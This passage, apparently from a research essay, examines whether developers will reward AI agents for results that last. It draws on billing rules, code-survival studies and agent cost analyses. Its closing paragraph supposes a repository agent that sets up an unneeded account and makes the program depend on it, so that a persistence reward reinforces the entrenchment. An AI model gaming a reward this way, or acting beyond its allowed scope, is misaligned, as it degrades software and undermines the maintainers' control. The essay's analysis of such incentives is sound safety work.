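Waiting also adds noise. Suppose 80% of good edits and 60% of bad ones survive the first day, and unrelated rewrites then delete half of the survivors over the following month. The gap in survival rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10, and a developer needs more than four times as many edits to tell good ones from bad. A longer window is worth the added noise only if it reveals something new, such as a bug that takes weeks to appear.

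Learning from real use is also less developed for agents that make a series of connected decisions. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of the statistical difficulties, describes such work with language models and real people as only beginning. The methods in use favour frequent actions that get quick reactions. If companies shift most of their training to real use, they will probably start with this kind of data, and the typical reward could then arrive sooner than in today's longest simulated tasks.

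## Commercial reasons to reward lasting results, and reasons not to

Late rewards are slow and noisy to train on, but developers might accept that if customers paid enough for results that last. The argument that they will (the second half of premise 5) has four steps:

1. Customers pay for problems that stay solved.
2. To earn that money, developers measure whether results last.
3. They release the versions that do best on this measure.
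4. Eventually, they train on it.

### What customers pay for

Customer-service companies come closest to selling lasting results. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its agent, Fin, resolves, according to Fin's pricing page. It counts a conversation as resolved after 24 hours of silence, but cancels the charge if the customer returns to the conversation for more help, even in a later billing period.

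This gives Intercom a reason to care about answers that fail later. At two million conversations a week and a 73% resolution rate, Intercom would lose about $14,500 a week at list price, or $750,000 a year, if 1% of customers with resolved conversations came back. But if a customer starts a new conversation about the same problem, Intercom keeps the original charge and can charge again if Fin resolves the new one.

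Zendesk, a competitor, argues in its marketing that most vendors optimize for activity and that a problem isn't truly resolved if the customer has to get back in touch. But its billing rules, described in *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, cover a much shorter period than this suggests. For standard messaging agents, Zendesk waits for 72 hours of inactivity and has an AI model check that the answer was relevant. For advanced messaging agents, a model evaluates the conversation two hours after the first message by default, and at most 72 hours after it.

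TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* calls Zendesk's commitment to outcome-based pricing one of the most important commercial shifts in business AI. But Zendesk introduced per-resolution pricing in August 2024, and a help page from that year already lists the 72-hour waiting period. More companies may be charging for outcomes, but Zendesk's waiting period for standard agents hasn't grown. A customer promised a refund within five working days can't tell after 72 hours whether the answer was true.

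Customers of coding agents mostly pay for usage, at published prices per million tokens, so a customer who asks an agent to repair its own work pays for both jobs. The agent's developer loses money on poor work only if the customer notices and switches to a competitor.

Competition favours agents that can work for longer. Cursor reports that in June 2026, about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), compared with more than four-fifths of those with at least 12 turns. Users merged 67% of the pull requests from the short conversations and 59% of those from the long ones, so about 22% of the short conversations ended in merged code, compared with at least 47% of the long ones. Z.ai also promotes GLM-5.2 with its scores on projects that take hours. But users merge code, and benchmarks score it, soon after the agent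 stops, so this kind of competition is a reason to train on longer episodes (premise 2) but not to wait longer for the reward.

### When passing tests isn't enough

A test suite can be a poor guide to whether an agent's work is useful, even at the moment the agent stops. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for real software problems, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The main analysis covered patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests.

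Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR had them review 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted 68% of these, and METR treated that rate as a full score. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which can make code harder to maintain.

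The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, which human contributors normally do, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The original human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results may not apply to whole repositories.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well.

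These findings are a good reason to replace or supplement tests, but they don't justify delaying the reward, because the maintainers could see the faults by reading the patch. A developer could train a model to imitate their reviews and use it to score each attempt as soon as the agent stops. A delayed reward is useful only for faults that a careful reviewer would miss, such as a design that becomes awkward when the project adds a feature six months later.

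Developers could also use real merge decisions as a reward, but these decisions are becoming less informative. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted work than they wrote on all pull requests in early 2024. If nobody reads the code closely before merging it, a merge is weak evidence that the code is good.

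### Twice the pull requests, 30% more releases

If agents' code regularly failed after merging, customers would have a stronger reason to demand code that lasts. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, looked for signs of this at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. They followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. After accounting for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attributed a 46% increase to AI.

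The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. Over both the 7 and 14 days after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't cover problems that take months to appear. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and the difficulty of maintaining the code.

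The company's own target is evidence against step 1, because it chose to count merged pull requests, a result it knew on the day of the merge. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21% over the same period.

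Other customers may be less satisfied with volume. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by as much as 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the 180% includes work by autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

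Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in the main app stores, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. Quartz (2026) adds that some of the code may not have shipped yet.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases mainly to the people who still have to review and launch the software. If they are right, developers can make their agents more valuable by training them to write code that needs less checking. That gives developers a strong incentive to reward quality, but most of that quality is visible when the agent finishes. Rewarding an agent for whether people use the finished app would delay the reward much longer, and usage would also depend on marketing, timing and the quality of the customer's idea.

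### Who changed the code, and why?

If a developer decided to reward code that lasts, it would have to work out how much of a late result was due to the agent.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025. They found that agent-written code went unchanged for at least as long as human-written code in the same projects. For lines that did change, the median time to the change was about 40 days, or 192 checkpoints at Cursor's rate of release.

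Also, only 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code fixed bugs, while 38.3% added features or made other improvements. A file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether it would change than the agent's code was. Simply rewarding code for surviving would therefore favour agents that happened to work on parts of a project that rarely change, and would penalize useful code that others soon built on.

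It can even be unclear who wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 pull requests that a public dataset attributes to agents. Agents had made all the substantive changes in 67%, agents and people had both contributed to 22%, and people had written everything in 6%. The rest were unclear.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, analysed the code in 88 different ways. Code by Devin, an autonomous coding agent, changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when each line counted as independent evidence, but in only three when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together. If someone reorganizes a project and deletes a thousand lines at once, that is closer to one piece of evidence than a thousand.

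A developer could reduce these problems by comparing an agent's code with other code in the same file, and by counting only changes that fix bugs. A company with enough users could average out much of the remaining noise. Cursor can also see which edits its own agent made, so authorship is less of a problem than in public data. A 40-day reward is therefore possible, though attribution makes it difficult.

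### Speed, cost and when long runs pay

Customers also want fast, cheap work, and developers can measure speed and cost immediately. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub announced a new model for its coding assistant, Copilot, and advertised a 35% cut in delay alongside better suggestions. Cursor publishes a ranking of models by score and average cost per task. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 56.5% at $10.51 a task, and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 scored 37.5% at $0.31. Customers have little reason to pay 34 times as much for a routine job that either model can do.

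Whether a long run is worth its cost depends on whether the agent keeps making progress. METR (2026) measures this with the expenditure horizon, the budget beyond which a human, rather than the agent, achieves more for the same money. The budget includes the cost of experiments.

In the model-training test described earlier, a further 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. But even the largest horizon, $3,300, is a small fraction of the estimated $250,000 of human effort that, according to The Decoder, went into the project.

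If an agent beats a human on a $1,000 budget, running it again may not double the gain. METR explains why by comparing the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples cheaply, but few are left for a second run. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) argues more generally that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all.

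METR's estimate may be too low for current agents. METR didn't test several newer models, and its setup probably wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But METR doubts a more efficient setup would change the horizon dramatically, because the agents had largely stopped improving.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is more optimistic about the economics. It estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as tasks have gotten longer. This addresses the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that costs might grow faster than the length of tasks agents can do.

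The estimates are compatible, because Redwood's figure concerns tasks that agents can complete, while METR's test continued after the agents had run out of good ideas. At $150 an hour, an eight-hour task costs $1,200 in human labour and about $36 with an agent. If the agent needs two attempts, the model costs about $72, but having a person spend an hour checking each attempt adds $300. Customers would then gain more from work they could trust without checking than from a cheaper model.

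Developers therefore have a reason to train agents that keep making progress and make fewer mistakes. Longer episodes may help with both. But METR could verify each improvement in under two minutes by rerunning the training program, so even a very long run of this kind wouldn't need a reward after it ended.

### Measuring, selecting and training

Companies measure whether agents' work lasts. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes Cursor's "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's proposed code that is still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor uses it in live tests to compare versions of its harness.

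GitHub also uses a measure of this kind to choose between models. It originally optimized Copilot for how often users accepted a suggestion, but found that this could favour short, simple ones. It now also counts the characters that users accept and then keep, and releases a model only if live tests show a statistically significant improvement. The new model raised this count by 20%.

However, the reinforcement learning rewards that GitHub describes depend on whether a suggestion is valid code, fits the surrounding code and saves the programmer effort, and GitHub doesn't list retention among them. Cursor hasn't published how long an edit must last to affect Composer's reward, if persistence affects it at all.

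| Use of a lasting result | Documented example | How long the result has to last |
|---|---|---|
| Charging customers | Fin and Zendesk | 24 hours of silence at Fin, and two to 72 hours at Zendesk |
| Measuring quality | Cursor's Keep Rate | Fixed intervals of unpublished length |
| Choosing between versions | GitHub's Copilot models and Cursor's harness | Unpublished |
| Training an agent | None with a published window of days or longer | — |

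The first three steps of the incentive argument therefore have some support, though over short or undisclosed periods, and the fourth remains a prediction. Also, when companies use a product test to choose between versions, the test can only count results that appear before it ends. A two-week test of a coding agent would miss more than half of the changes that Rahman and colleagues observed, since the median change came after 40 days.

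Developers can also use late results without delaying rewards. They could train several models with different immediate rewards, see which model's code lasts longest, and use that model's reward in later training. GitHub already revises rewards that produce bad habits. When an early version of its training led to long suggestions padded with comments, the company added a penalty for unnecessary commentary. Training this way could reinforce careful groundwork, but only if the grader gave credit for it when the agent stopped.

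Training directly on persistence would carry a different risk, since code can last simply because it is hard to remove. If the repository agent made many parts of the program depend on the extra account it had set up, the maintainers might keep the account to avoid breaking those parts. A reward for code that survives 40 days would then reinforce creating the account and making the program depend on it, even if neither improved the software.
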